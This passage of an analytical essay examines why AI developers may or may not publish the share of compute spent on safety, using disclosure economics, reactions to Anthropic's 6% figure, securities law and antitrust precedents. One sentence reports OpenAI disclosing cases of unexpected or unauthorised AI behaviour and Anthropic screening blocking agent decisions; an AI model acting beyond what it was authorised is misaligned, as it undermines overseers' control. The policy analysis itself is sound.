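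The second benchmark comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. They called on large technology companies and public funders to set aside "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" for what Gan summarises as safety and ethical use.

Anthropic's 6% looks poor beside OpenAI's 20% and the third requested by Bengio and colleagues. But Bengio and colleagues meant a third of the budget, which also pays for staff, while Anthropic reported a share of compute. If a lab spends 70% of its research budget on compute and 30% on people, and safety gets 6% of the compute and 20% of the people, then safety takes 10.2% of the budget. That is still far short of a third but well above 6%, and few readers of a headline will do the calculation.

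Critics could also take a benchmark from a hypothetical scenario. Gan's paper includes one called full speed, in which the developer gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. Safety gets about 9% of the research compute, so a critic could say that Anthropic does less for safety than a hypothetical company working at full speed. The comparison would be unfair, because Gan took the scenario from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from any company's records.

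### Why silence should look bad

In 1981 two economists gave a reason to expect companies to publish anyway. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, each considered a seller who knows how good a product is and a buyer who does not. The seller may keep quiet but cannot get away with lying, because the buyer can check what the seller says. Buyers assume that a seller with good news would share it, so they take silence as bad news. The best of the silent sellers then disclose to avoid being judged with the rest. Buyers think even less of the sellers who are still silent, so the best of those disclose too, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

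Suppose four developers have safety shares of 12, 8, 6 and 2. The public knows these four values but not which company has which, and it assumes each silent company has the average share of the silent group. If nobody reports, each company is assumed to be at 7, so the company at 12 gains 5 points by reporting. The other three then average 5.3, so the company at 8 reports too. The last two average 4, so the company at 6 also reports. Everyone then knows that the remaining company is at 2, whether it reports or not.

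Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows how a disclosure cost stops this process. In the model, a manager learns something about a firm's value and decides whether to tell investors, knowing that disclosure will cost the firm, for example by helping competitors. If the manager stays silent, investors can't tell whether the news is bad or is fairly good but not good enough to justify the cost. Managers therefore disclose only news above a threshold, and a higher cost raises the threshold.

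A company that reports its safety share might lose some secrecy, have to do the work of measuring, face legal risk and be the only company that critics can quote. Suppose these drawbacks together are as bad for the company as losing 3 points of safety share in the public's eyes. (This excludes the embarrassment of a low figure, which the score already includes.) The company at 12 still reports, because it ends up with 9 and would otherwise get 7. The three silent companies now average 5.3. The company at 8 would end up with only 5 by reporting, so it stays silent, and the two below it have even less reason to report.

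| Cost of reporting, in points | Who reports | Public's estimate for each silent company |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 | 12, 8 and 6 | 2 |
| Between 2 and 2.7 | 12 and 8 | 4 |
| Between 2.7 and 5 | 12 | 5.3 |
| More than 5 | Nobody | 7 |

The table assumes that everyone starts out silent, which was roughly true before September 2026. If the public instead already expected the top three companies to report, it would assume that any silent company was at 2. At a cost of 3, the company at 8 would net 5 by reporting and the company at 6 would net 3, both more than 2, so both would keep reporting. Reporting can therefore continue at a cost that would have kept it from starting, which makes it harder to be the second or third company to report than to be one of many.

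Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) shows that firms can stay silent even when disclosure is free, as long as outsiders are unsure whether they have the information. Suppose there are twelve developers, three at each of the safety shares 12, 8, 6 and 2, and one in each group has never measured its share. The six that know they are at 12, 8 or 6 report. The two that know they are at 2 stay silent, and the public cannot tell them from the four that have not measured. These six silent developers average 5.3, so the public's estimate for a silent developer at 2 is more than double its real share.

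This kind of doubt is reasonable for safety shares. Dean and Larsen's proposed method starts with a log of every job on a company's computers, including who ran it, on which chips, and with what code and data. The company then sorts the jobs by purpose, partly with AI and partly by hand. A developer without such a log can truthfully say that it does not know its safety share, and a developer that expects an embarrassing answer has a reason not to start one. Anthropic has weakened this excuse for all developers by producing a figure and describing its methods.

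Anthropic can no longer use the excuse either. It intends to publish its new measures regularly, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, so outsiders will expect the next figure. If its safety share fell to 3%, Anthropic, unlike its rivals, would have to choose between publishing the drop with an explanation and leaving the number out, which would make people suspicious.

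### When every company can claim 12

Grossman and Milgrom's argument works only if outsiders can check what a company says. Suppose instead that each of the four developers can reach 12 by choosing its own definition of safety and its own total. This is plausible because the choice of definition alone moved the invented company's share of research compute from 4% to 20%. All four can then claim 12 without quite lying, so a sensible reader learns nothing from the claim and gives each company the average of 7, as if it had said nothing. Even the company that really is at 12 gains nothing by reporting. If reporting also takes away 3 points, each company that reports ends up with 4 instead of 7, so all four do better to keep quiet.

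A careful company is worse off if readers take the numbers at face value. KSL reports that Anthropic called its figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when that compute advanced safety and capability equally. A rival could count the same kind of work as safety and publish a higher safety share without doing more safety research. Anthropic would then look worse to readers because it had used the stricter rule. A company that expects this from its rivals has a reason to count generously too, or to delay reporting until someone settles the definition of safety work.

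### Reactions to Anthropic's 6%

The 6% figure seems to have drawn little reaction. Reuters described the release as "one of the most detailed public windows" into how leading AI companies work, but it opened with the 26% of AI research and development inside Anthropic that the company's model Claude "leads", and gave the safety share in the last paragraph. Wheatley was also fairly favourable and presented the measurements as a way to put Amodei's plan for a slowdown into practice.

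News outlets disagreed about what Anthropic had reported. According to KSL, the safety share rose to 12% for research that AI carried out itself, whereas EconoTimes applied the 12% to AI-driven work of every kind, not just safety. The two readings cannot both be right, and they have very different implications for Anthropic's reputation. KSL's reading means that AI agents spend twice as large a share of their compute on safety as the company does overall, while the figure in EconoTimes does not measure safety. A company thinking of publishing has to allow for this kind of confusion, especially if its figures need two or three definitions to make sense.

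The hostile reaction was mostly to the 26%. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy and often scrutinises AI companies, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that seemed at odds with its concern for safety. The list, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes the 26% and, separately, Anthropic's massive use of compute to speed up AI research, but not the 6%. So within six weeks of Anthropic volunteering the 26%, a critic was using it against the company. Amodei replied that the 26% and the compute use were ordinary business from before his call for a slowdown. He also wrote that something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism nearly every day.

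Openness about safety did not protect Anthropic from wider attacks either. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes how prominent people in AI safety broke with the company before its shares began trading in November. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on letting AI build more powerful AI by itself. These critics object to what Anthropic is building, so a safety share of 12% would probably not have changed their minds.

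This is weak support for the idea that reporting a low safety share brings heavy criticism. However, Anthropic published its 6% alongside more striking numbers and already had a reputation for caution. A company with neither advantage might face more criticism.

Developers also disclose some embarrassing information despite the risk of criticism. KSL reports that the day before Anthropic's release, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour and said it would publish reports on such behaviour regularly. Anthropic revealed that its screening had blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions its AI agents made in August, or over 21,000 decisions. A company can present an incident as a fault that it found and fixed, and some incidents would come out anyway. But a low safety share is harder to explain away, because it reflects how managers chose to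 use the company's computers.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, surveys developers as part of grading them for its AI Safety Index. In 2026 five of the nine companies completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and all of them except Alibaba got failing grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C.

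Grossman and Milgrom's argument predicts this pattern, in which the weaker companies stay silent. But nine companies is a small sample, and the grading method partly produces the result. The seven reviewers relied largely on published policies, research and company disclosures, with the survey as a supplement, so a company that discloses little can get a low grade for that reason alone. A company might also refuse to take part because it expects an unfair test, even if it has good answers. Mistral, which publishes the weights of its models (the learned numbers that let anyone run and modify them), told Axios that the index penalises open models like its own.

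A company can complete the survey without answering every question. The 2025 questionnaire, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) published with Anthropic's answers, let a company choose "Prefer not to answer" about its whistleblowing policy and skip that whole section. A question about safety share could offer the same option, so a company could take part without disclosing its number.

Participation in the survey has grown, however. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that companies at first showed little or no interest in it. As more companies respond, a refusal becomes more noticeable, much as it does in the model once the public expects reports. Still, describing a policy is easier than publishing a percentage that anyone can compare with one-third.

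The index also gave companies a reason to be careful about what they promise. Its reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping commitments to pause development if their systems became too dangerous. Companies that never made such commitments could not be criticized for this. Yet these four ranked highest in the index, so their earlier promises did not leave them worse off than the rest. The fear of criticism may be somewhat exaggerated, at least where the critics also compare companies.

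### Legal risk from a precise figure

A company's lawyers may also prefer vague language. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. The Commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. It also expects a company to have evidence for a factual claim before making it. "We take safety seriously" is nearly impossible to disprove, but a claim such as "Safety took 6% of our research compute from 13 to 20 July" could be checked against the company's logs and found false.

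Securities law favours vagueness in much the same way. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements of important facts and statements that mislead by leaving out important facts. Investors who sue must show, among other things, that the company acted knowingly or recklessly and that the deception cost them money. Courts often dismiss claims about general statements, such as a commitment to high standards, on the grounds that no reasonable investor would rely on such statements.

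Saying nothing is safer still. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that deals with misleading statements, whereas a half-truth can. A developer that never mentions its safety share is therefore hard to sue under that provision. It would be easier to sue one that announced a share of 12.5% without saying that half of its "safety" compute went to screening customers' requests. US law also gives some protection to forecasts that come with proper warnings, but not to statements about the past, so reporting a measured share for last year could carry more legal risk than promising one for next year.

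Anthropic has had more reason to think about this since it became a listed company. Nolan reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion after its first day of trading and had fallen closer to $1 trillion by late November. After a fall like that, shareholders' lawyers often search a company's past statements for anything misleading, although the fall itself is not proof that the company misled anyone. A lawsuit over the 6% figure would probably be weak. Anthropic called it an estimate and named the week it covered, and investors would have to show that the difference between, say, 6% and 4% mattered to them and that the error caused their loss.

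Dean and Larsen want companies to face more of this risk. They recommend that developers publish compute shares in documents where the law punishes misreporting, beginning with the safety frameworks that California's frontier AI law requires and moving to financial disclosures as soon as possible. They expect chief executives and boards to check the numbers more carefully if a false one could get them into trouble. This would make a published share more believable, as Grossman and Milgrom's argument requires, but it would also raise the cost of disclosure, which keeps companies quiet in Verrecchia's argument. A company could reduce the risk a good deal by stating its definition, the total it divides by and the period covered, and by keeping the records behind the number.

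### Criticism of companies that stay silent

Developers who stay silent can also draw criticism. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a top British AI safety institute for testing. Ruberry (2026) reported the refusal in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Anthropic's refusal to give Byrne the full METR assessment also became public.

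But in both cases Anthropic had turned down a specific request, which gave reporters an event to write about. A company that has never published its safety share gives them much less to report. If five developers all keep quiet, critics can complain about the industry and each company takes only part of the blame, whereas the first to publish takes all the criticism of its own number. This would change if someone asked every developer for the same figure on the same day and published a list of those that refused, as the Future of Life Institute does with its survey.

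Reporting first can also bring rewards. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses an essay in which Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and says that those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. If a published safety share attracted enough good recruits to be worth 2 points in the example, the cost of reporting would fall from 3 to 1, and the companies at 12, 8 and 6 would all report. Mowshowitz likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. There is little sign so far that anyone chooses an employer by its safety share, and a company at 2% could hardly expect to attract recruits by publishing that figure.

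## What competition law says about sharing figures and agreeing definitions

A developer willing to accept criticism can publish the share of its effort that goes to safety on its own. For a common standard, competitors would have to agree on what counts as safety work and perhaps share their figures with one another. Agreements between competitors draw scrutiny under competition law (called antitrust law in the US), and how much depends on what they agree about and what information they exchange.

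### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main US rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court has long read this as banning only unreasonable restraints, because every contract limits what someone may do and a literal reading would outlaw almost all of them.

Section 1 applies only when there is an agreement, which can be unwritten and which courts can infer from the circumstances. Copying a competitor is not enough to establish one. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers complained that regional telephone companies had all stayed out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court held that the complaint should fail because it described parallel behaviour without facts suggesting an agreement. By that test, the loss curves that OpenAI and Anthropic published in late 2026 raise little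 concern. Anthropic was responding to a post that anyone could read, and nothing public suggests that the two companies arranged the exchange beforehand.

When competitors do have an agreement, courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the first, some kinds of agreement are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without asking about their effects or the companies' motives. Price fixing and dividing up customers are the standard examples, and agreements to restrict output are usually treated the same way. The Justice Department can prosecute such agreements as crimes, and individuals can go to prison for up to ten years.

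Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants have to show a benefit to competition, such as a better product or buyers who can compare products more easily. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the defendants could have achieved the benefit in a less harmful way. Most US antitrust cases are decided under this rule, according to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025). It gives defendants a better chance than the per se rule does, but it is slow, expensive and hard to predict.

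The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce competition law, as do the states, and private parties can sue for three times their losses. Each conspirator is liable for the whole amount. If five developers had an illegal agreement that cost their customers $100 million, a court could award the customers $300 million, and they could collect all of it from one developer.

### Four acts in order of risk

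| Act | Agreement between competitors? | Likely test | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company publishes its own safety figure | No | Section 1 does not apply | Very low |
| Companies jointly write a definition of safety work | Yes | Rule of reason | Low |
| Companies pass each other current figures | Usually | Rule of reason | Moderate, or high if the figures reveal capacity or plans |
| Companies agree a minimum safety share or a limit on capabilities research | Yes | Possibly the per se rule | High |

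A company that publishes its own figure has not made an agreement with anyone, but it should be careful about adding conditions. A statement such as "We will cut capabilities research by a fifth if our competitors do the same" could look like an invitation to collude, which the FTC can challenge under the FTC Act even if nobody accepts.

Companies that write a definition together are agreeing on what a term means, and each still decides how much safety work to do. Courts generally judge joint standard-setting under the rule of reason, because shared standards help buyers compare products. The usual danger is that some members rig the standard against a competitor. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards body's annual meeting with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. The Supreme Court let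 stand a verdict for a plastic conduit maker.

A definition of safety work could also favour some companies over others. A company with heavy customer traffic spends a lot of compute on misuse classifiers, so it would look worse if its rivals voted to exclude that compute from the definition. But a low safety share does not keep a product off the market the way the electrical code did, so the outvoted company would struggle to prove harm to competition. The larger risk is probably that people in the meeting start comparing their current numbers to test the definition, which would move the discussion from the second row of the table to the third.

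Sharing figures is riskier than agreeing definitions because each company may use what it learns to decide how hard to compete. A rival learns fairly little from the share of effort a company puts into safety, but a great deal from its chip capacity for the next quarter.

### Why a minimum share or a research limit is the most dangerous

Frontier developers compete mainly by making their models more capable. An agreement to do less capabilities research is therefore an agreement to compete less, and a court could easily see it as a restriction on output.

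Felstead analyzes a related proposal by Jonas Schuett and Jide Alaga, under which developers would stop work on a model that fails tests for dangerous abilities. A developer that pauses on its own raises little antitrust concern. Competitors that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk that a court will find the contract illegal per se. If each company instead signs separately with the same outside auditor, the risk is somewhere in between, because one company's failed test would still stop its rivals' work. Developers that pause because a law requires it do not violate antitrust law.

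A minimum safety share is somewhat easier to defend. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 1,000 research chips for safety and joins an agreement to reach 10%. It can move 40 chips from capabilities research to safety, which cuts capabilities research from 940 chips to 900, or it can keep all 940 and add new safety chips until it has about 104. The second way takes nothing from capabilities research, so the companies could argue that their agreement concerns the quality of their work and doesn't limit its quantity. This argument is weaker if chips are scarce and everyone knows that members will comply by moving chips out of capabilities research.

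Good intentions would be a weaker legal defence than the companies might hope. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body forbade its members to discuss prices until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Supreme Court refused to consider the argument because Congress had already chosen competition and the engineers were in effect objecting to that choice. Developers would be making much the same argument if they defended a limit on research by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

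An antitrust expert cited this case in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of opinion on safety agreements between AI companies. The expert doubted that the agencies could lawfully treat safety benefits as offsetting lost competition. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. But courts sometimes decline to apply the per se rule to an arrangement they have little experience with, as Felstead points out, and no court has yet ruled on anything like a minimum safety share.

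### Three cases on exchanging information

In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled that eighteen companies had broken competition law by exchanging price information, even though they had not agreed to charge the same price. The companies made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern United States, and told each other on request what price they had last charged or quoted to a particular customer. The Court reasoned that there were few large sellers, that boxes were much the same whoever made them, and that knowing a rival's price tended to keep prices close together.

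*United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) clarified the law and made it somewhat less strict. Plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering customers. The Court said that such exchanges can make a market more competitive and are not illegal per se. Judges should consider mainly the structure of the industry and the nature of the information. Exchanges of current prices pose the greatest risk to competition.

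The third case, *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), was about pay. An employee sued 14 oil and petrochemical companies that had shared detailed salary information about managers, professionals and technical staff. The employee alleged that together they employed 80 to 90% of the industry's workforce. The companies surveyed current pay and future salary budgets, used a consultant to process the data, and held regular meetings about the results. A federal appeals court in New York allowed the case to proceed under the rule of reason, but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law. The judges were concerned that the data was recent and specific and that employees could not see it.

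Like these companies, AI developers are few in number. But their products differ more than cardboard boxes do, and a safety share is not a price, so *Container* is a fairly distant precedent for exchanging safety shares. *Todd* is a closer precedent for sharing staff data, because developers compete for the same researchers. A headcount alone is probably harmless. But if a company reports that it has 150 safety researchers and pays them $90 million in total, its rivals can work out that their average pay is $600,000. Anyone designing a standard that measures safety effort in both people and money would need to consider this.

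### Agri Stats and the protection an aggregator gives

Competitors often hope to avoid these problems by sending their numbers to an independent aggregator. The Justice Department's case against Agri Stats, a benchmarking firm, is the best recent test of whether this works.

For years, the largest American chicken, pork and turkey processors sent Agri Stats their prices, costs, output and profit margins. The firm audited and standardized the figures, then sold them back in reports that usually named the companies. A processor could see, for example, that its chicken breasts had the fifth-highest price of six, and how much more it would earn at the average price. The Justice Department and six states claimed that sharing these figures raised prices and reduced output.

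The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) says that the government's economist, Marc Rysman, found chicken processors were nearly twice as likely to raise prices that the reports showed to be low as to lower prices that the reports showed to be high. After allowing for other causes, he estimated that pork prices fell by up to 14.7% and turkey prices by up to 13.6% once processors stopped taking part. The two sides settled, so no trial tested these estimates.

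The department's statement lists what makes an exchange risky:

- The information is commercially sensitive, such as prices, output or costs.
- It is detailed, especially if it identifies single companies.
- It is recent. Even figures several months old may count as recent if companies only make the relevant decision once a year.
- It is reliable, for example because a trusted third party has audited it.
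- Only one side of the market can see it. Agri Stats refused to sell its reports to grocers and restaurants.

Outside checks pose a problem for anyone designing a common standard for safety effort, because they make a safety figure more credible to the public but also more useful to competitors. A group that published its results for everyone, however, would avoid the secrecy that made Agri Stats' reports so valuable to processors. The age of a figure also matters, because a four-month-old figure may still describe the current plan if developers set their compute budgets annually.

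The court refused in April 2026 to rule for Agri Stats without a trial, which was due to start on 18 May, according to a statement by the advocacy group Economic Liberties that condemns the government for settling. The parties filed a proposed judgment on 7 May. It would ban Agri Stats' sales reports and allow most other data on production, costs and labour only as industry averages or averages by quartile. The firm would also have to sell most of its remaining reports to anyone who wants them, and a monitor would oversee it for up to seven years.

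*United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026), a notice dated 5 June, opened 60 days of public comment. The court must then decide whether the judgment is in the public interest, and there was no sign by early December that it had. In the meantime, an interim order of 18 May requires Agri Stats to follow the terms. The firm also settled with consumers who had bought chicken, without paying them. A judge approved that settlement on 1 September, according to *US judge approves Agri Stats settlement, finds value in behavioral changes* (Vickers, 2026).

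The government sued only Agri Stats, but private buyers sued the processors that were its members. PYMNTS's *Turkey Buyers Secure Final Approval of $90M Price-Fixing Settlements* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge approved about $90 million in settlements involving six turkey producers. Settling does not prove that a company broke the law, but it shows how much a lawsuit can cost. Landlords have also been sued over their use of RealPage, a company whose software recommended rents using data from competing properties. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in the third quarter of 2026, and that a court let several states proceed against RealPage and three more landlords.

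Using an aggregator does not make an exchange lawful, but it lets competitors take part without seeing each other's numbers, provided that the aggregator releases only results too old and too general to guide anyone's decisions.

### The former safe harbour for surveys

Until 2023, companies had a fairly precise idea of how old and how general the results should be. In 1996 the two federal agencies had published a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which they would not normally object to a survey. They wrote it for health care, but other industries treated it as applying to them too. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, from a think tank called the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, sets out the conditions:

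- A third party manages the survey.
- The data is more than three months old.
- At least five participants contribute to each statistic.
- No participant accounts for more than 25% of any statistic by weight.
- Nobody can work out a single participant's data from the results.

Suppose five developers asked an aggregator to publish their average safety share, weighted by each one's research compute. Their weights are 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%. The group has just enough members, but it fails the fourth condition because the largest developer's weight is above the 25% limit.

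Real developers would probably have failed too. Epoch AI's median estimates for December 2025, described earlier, put OpenAI at about 28% of five developers' combined compute and Google DeepMind at about 26%. Those estimates cover all compute, so the weights for research alone could differ.

The invented group could try to fix the problem by recruiting new members with a combined weight of 20, which would bring the total to 120 and the largest developer's share to exactly 25%. Few companies are big enough to add that much weight. Alternatively, the aggregator could count the two largest developers as 22.5 each, making each 25% of a total of 90.

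The simplest fix is an unweighted average, in which each of the five developers counts for 20%, but this changes what the number means. If the five safety shares are 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%, starting with the largest developer, the unweighted average is 8% and the weighted average is 7%. The unweighted average overstates the industry's safety effort because the largest developer has the smallest safety share.

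The group might still fail the last condition. If the four smaller companies also published their own shares, anyone could multiply the average of 8% by five, subtract those four figures and find that the largest company's share was 4%. Anthropic has already published its share for one week, so a real group might start with one member's figure partly known.

The proposed Agri Stats judgment is much looser on the size of contributors:

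| Rule | Fewest contributors | Largest share allowed | Five developers, the largest at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former survey safe harbour | 5 | 25% | Fail |
| Agri Stats, statistics covering at least half of a meat segment's sales | 3 | 70% | Pass |
| New product categories in price reports by Agri Stats' subsidiary, EMI | 5 | 50% | Pass |

Under a settlement, Agri Stats' data must be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days old if it reflects decisions about production. But the settlement is with one firm and also imposes a monitor and other restrictions, so AI developers can't assume that following the same age limits would make their own sharing lawful.

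A survey that fell outside the safe harbour was not automatically illegal, but the agencies might review it under the rule of reason. Every survey is now in that position, because the Justice Department withdrew the safe harbour in February 2023 and the FTC did the same in July. A department official explained that modern software can make even older, combined data useful to competitors.

### Withdrawn guidelines and the search for new ones

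In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They argued that the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions, relied on outdated methods, risked creating safe harbours with no basis in the statutes and did not address technologies such as AI. They did not publish a replacement.

The old guidelines would have helped frontier developers less than critics of their withdrawal suggest. Their main safe harbour covered collaborations whose members together had no more than 20% of a market, and the leading developers combined would almost certainly have exceeded that. A separate safe harbour for research ventures applied only if at least three comparable research efforts remained outside the venture. But the guidelines also explained how the agencies would analyse collaborations outside the safe harbours, which would still be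 useful to companies with large market shares.

Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the withdrawal, now chairs the FTC. In February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public what new guidelines should contain. The FTC listed algorithmic pricing and information sharing among the possible topics and originally set a deadline of 24 April for responses.

Several groups asked for help with AI. ITIF wanted the survey safe harbour back as a starting point, with more freedom for data that is old, combined or anonymous. The International Center for Law & Economics proposed protecting data sharing of any size on four conditions: an independent party runs it, the data is combined or anonymous, market participants can get access on equal terms, and current prices, output, capacity and business plans are excluded. A yearly average safety share would fit those conditions quite well,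 but current chip counts would not, because they reveal capacity.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market research group, went further and asked for a safe harbour specifically for work on AI safety and security. It quoted Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, who would deny protection to companies that exchange sensitive information their project does not need. This rule would work for safety reporting, because developers writing a definition need to describe the kinds of work they do, but don't need to know how many chips their rivals give to each kind.

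The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). In September, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible AI safety collaborations before judging them (Law360, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). Most of the experts whose views the Chamber published on 17 November opposed an exemption but saw value in guidance. The agencies do not appear to have issued new guidelines by early December. Congress could also act, and *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) discusses a bill meant to protect cooperation on AI security.

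### Protections that remain

In the meantime, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives companies some protection. Congress passed it in 1984 to cover joint research and extended it to joint production in 1993. Courts must apply the rule of reason to ventures that qualify, and if the members notify the agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who sues them can recover only actual losses, not triple that amount. In the earlier example, the five developers would owe $100 million instead of $300 million. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, thinks that well-drafted safety projects could qualify, since the Act covers testing, experiments and the exchange of research information.

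The Act does not protect exchanges of information about costs, sales or prices unless the joint venture reasonably requires them, and it does not cover agreements that restrict output. It also generally excludes agreements that restrict members' other research. A joint project to develop ways of measuring safety compute might therefore qualify, but a promise to limit capabilities research almost certainly would not.

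A 2004 law, the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act, gives similar protection to bodies that write standards. To qualify, a body has to be open, balance the interests of those involved, decide by consensus and allow appeals. A committee of five developers meeting in private would not qualify. The law protects the organisation but not the companies taking part, so a developer that used a standards meeting to swap figures could still face triple damages.

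Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They describe the plan in writing, and the department says whether it currently expects to challenge it. In 2020, for instance, the department told Avanci, which licenses 5G patents on behalf of many owners, that its plan was unlikely to harm competition. The FTC offers advisory opinions for much the same purpose.

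A letter does not bind the courts, the states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind. Requesting one takes work, and the department normally publishes both the request and its reply. But a proposal to define safety work and publish one yearly average is a good candidate because it can be described in a few pages. One of the Chamber's experts hoped that the agencies would answer such requests promptly, with an emphasis that suggests they have not always done so. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, also thinks that companies have more room to coordinate than the debate implies. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several existing routes with different degrees of protection.

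### The European Union's rules

Developers that sell in Europe also have to comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which covers both agreements and "concerted practices", a looser kind of coordination. A single meeting can amount to a concerted practice. If a company receives a competitor's sensitive plans and stays in the market, courts presume that it has taken them into account unless it can show otherwise, for example by proving that it objected openly. Passing current figures to a rival is therefore somewhat riskier in Europe than in the United States.

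The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors are more detailed than current US agency guidance. They treat exchanges of current sensitive information, which can include production capacity, as likely to be unlawful, and exchanges of old or combined data handled by an independent party as less risky. As in the Agri Stats case, companies can still break the law by exchanging information through a third party. The guidelines set no fixed age at which data becomes harmless and have no equivalent of the 25% limit, so the five developers could not establish that an exchange was lawful just by checking it against numerical limits.

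The guidelines are clearer about standards. An agreement on a standard normally raises no problem if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and everyone can use the standard on fair terms. A shared definition of safety work could meet all four conditions fairly easily. The Commission has also created a soft safe harbour for sustainability standards. It defines sustainability broadly enough to include human rights, but nobody has tested whether AI safety would count.

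Article 101 specifically mentions agreements that limit "technical development", so a joint limit on capabilities research would carry at least as much legal risk in Europe. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on the cleaning of diesel exhaust. The three companies had agreed on the size of the tanks that hold the cleaning fluid and had reassured each other that none of them would clean exhaust much better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the others.

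A minimum safety share could have the same effect if every developer understood that nobody would go above it. The carmakers had also worked together on a standard filler neck for the tanks and discussed quality standards for the fluid, and the Commission told them it had no objection to either.

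## Whether antitrust fear is what holds companies back

Two developers could probably meet to agree on a definition of safety work without breaking the law. Their lawyers may still advise against it, because even a lawful meeting can lead to an expensive lawsuit and the companies may gain little from meeting.

Suppose a lawyer thinks a meeting has a 1% chance of leading to a lawsuit that would cost the company $100 million to fight or settle, so the expected cost is $1 million. If the meeting could help stop a fraud that costs the company $50 million a year, the lawyer will probably approve it with some conditions. If a meeting with the same legal risk is about how to count safety researchers, and the company expects no benefit from it, $1 million is too much.

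Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that a developer's chief lawyer has to ask whether the company wants to spend years in court, with the threat of triple damages, further class actions, and lawsuits from state attorneys general even if federal enforcers choose not to sue. Felstead argues that this prospect deters companies even from cooperation that a court would allow. The paper is about a joint pause in AI development, which is much riskier legally than a joint definition of safety effort but would also do more for safety.

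Lawyers also have a personal reason to be cautious. If they approve a meeting and it leads to a lawsuit, they will have to explain the decision, but few people will complain if the meeting never takes place.

### Evidence that companies are cautious

Developers have raised antitrust concerns for years. Schnabel and Crane write that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all called for government action and suggested that these concerns hinder joint work on security risks. In off-the-record discussions, employees of some leading developers often cite their in-house lawyers' worries as a central reason for not cooperating more. Schnabel and Crane also quote the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, which predicted in a 2024 analysis that, without guidance or a safe harbour, company lawyers would be "unlikely to allow any significant cooperation or communication between rank and file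 employees".

Part of the difficulty is practical, because lawyers have to examine the facts of each proposed contact. Schnabel and Crane think the law is too unclear for lawyers to let researchers approach their counterparts at other companies directly. A busy researcher may not bother to ask the lawyers, and startups with few lawyers probably find these reviews even harder.

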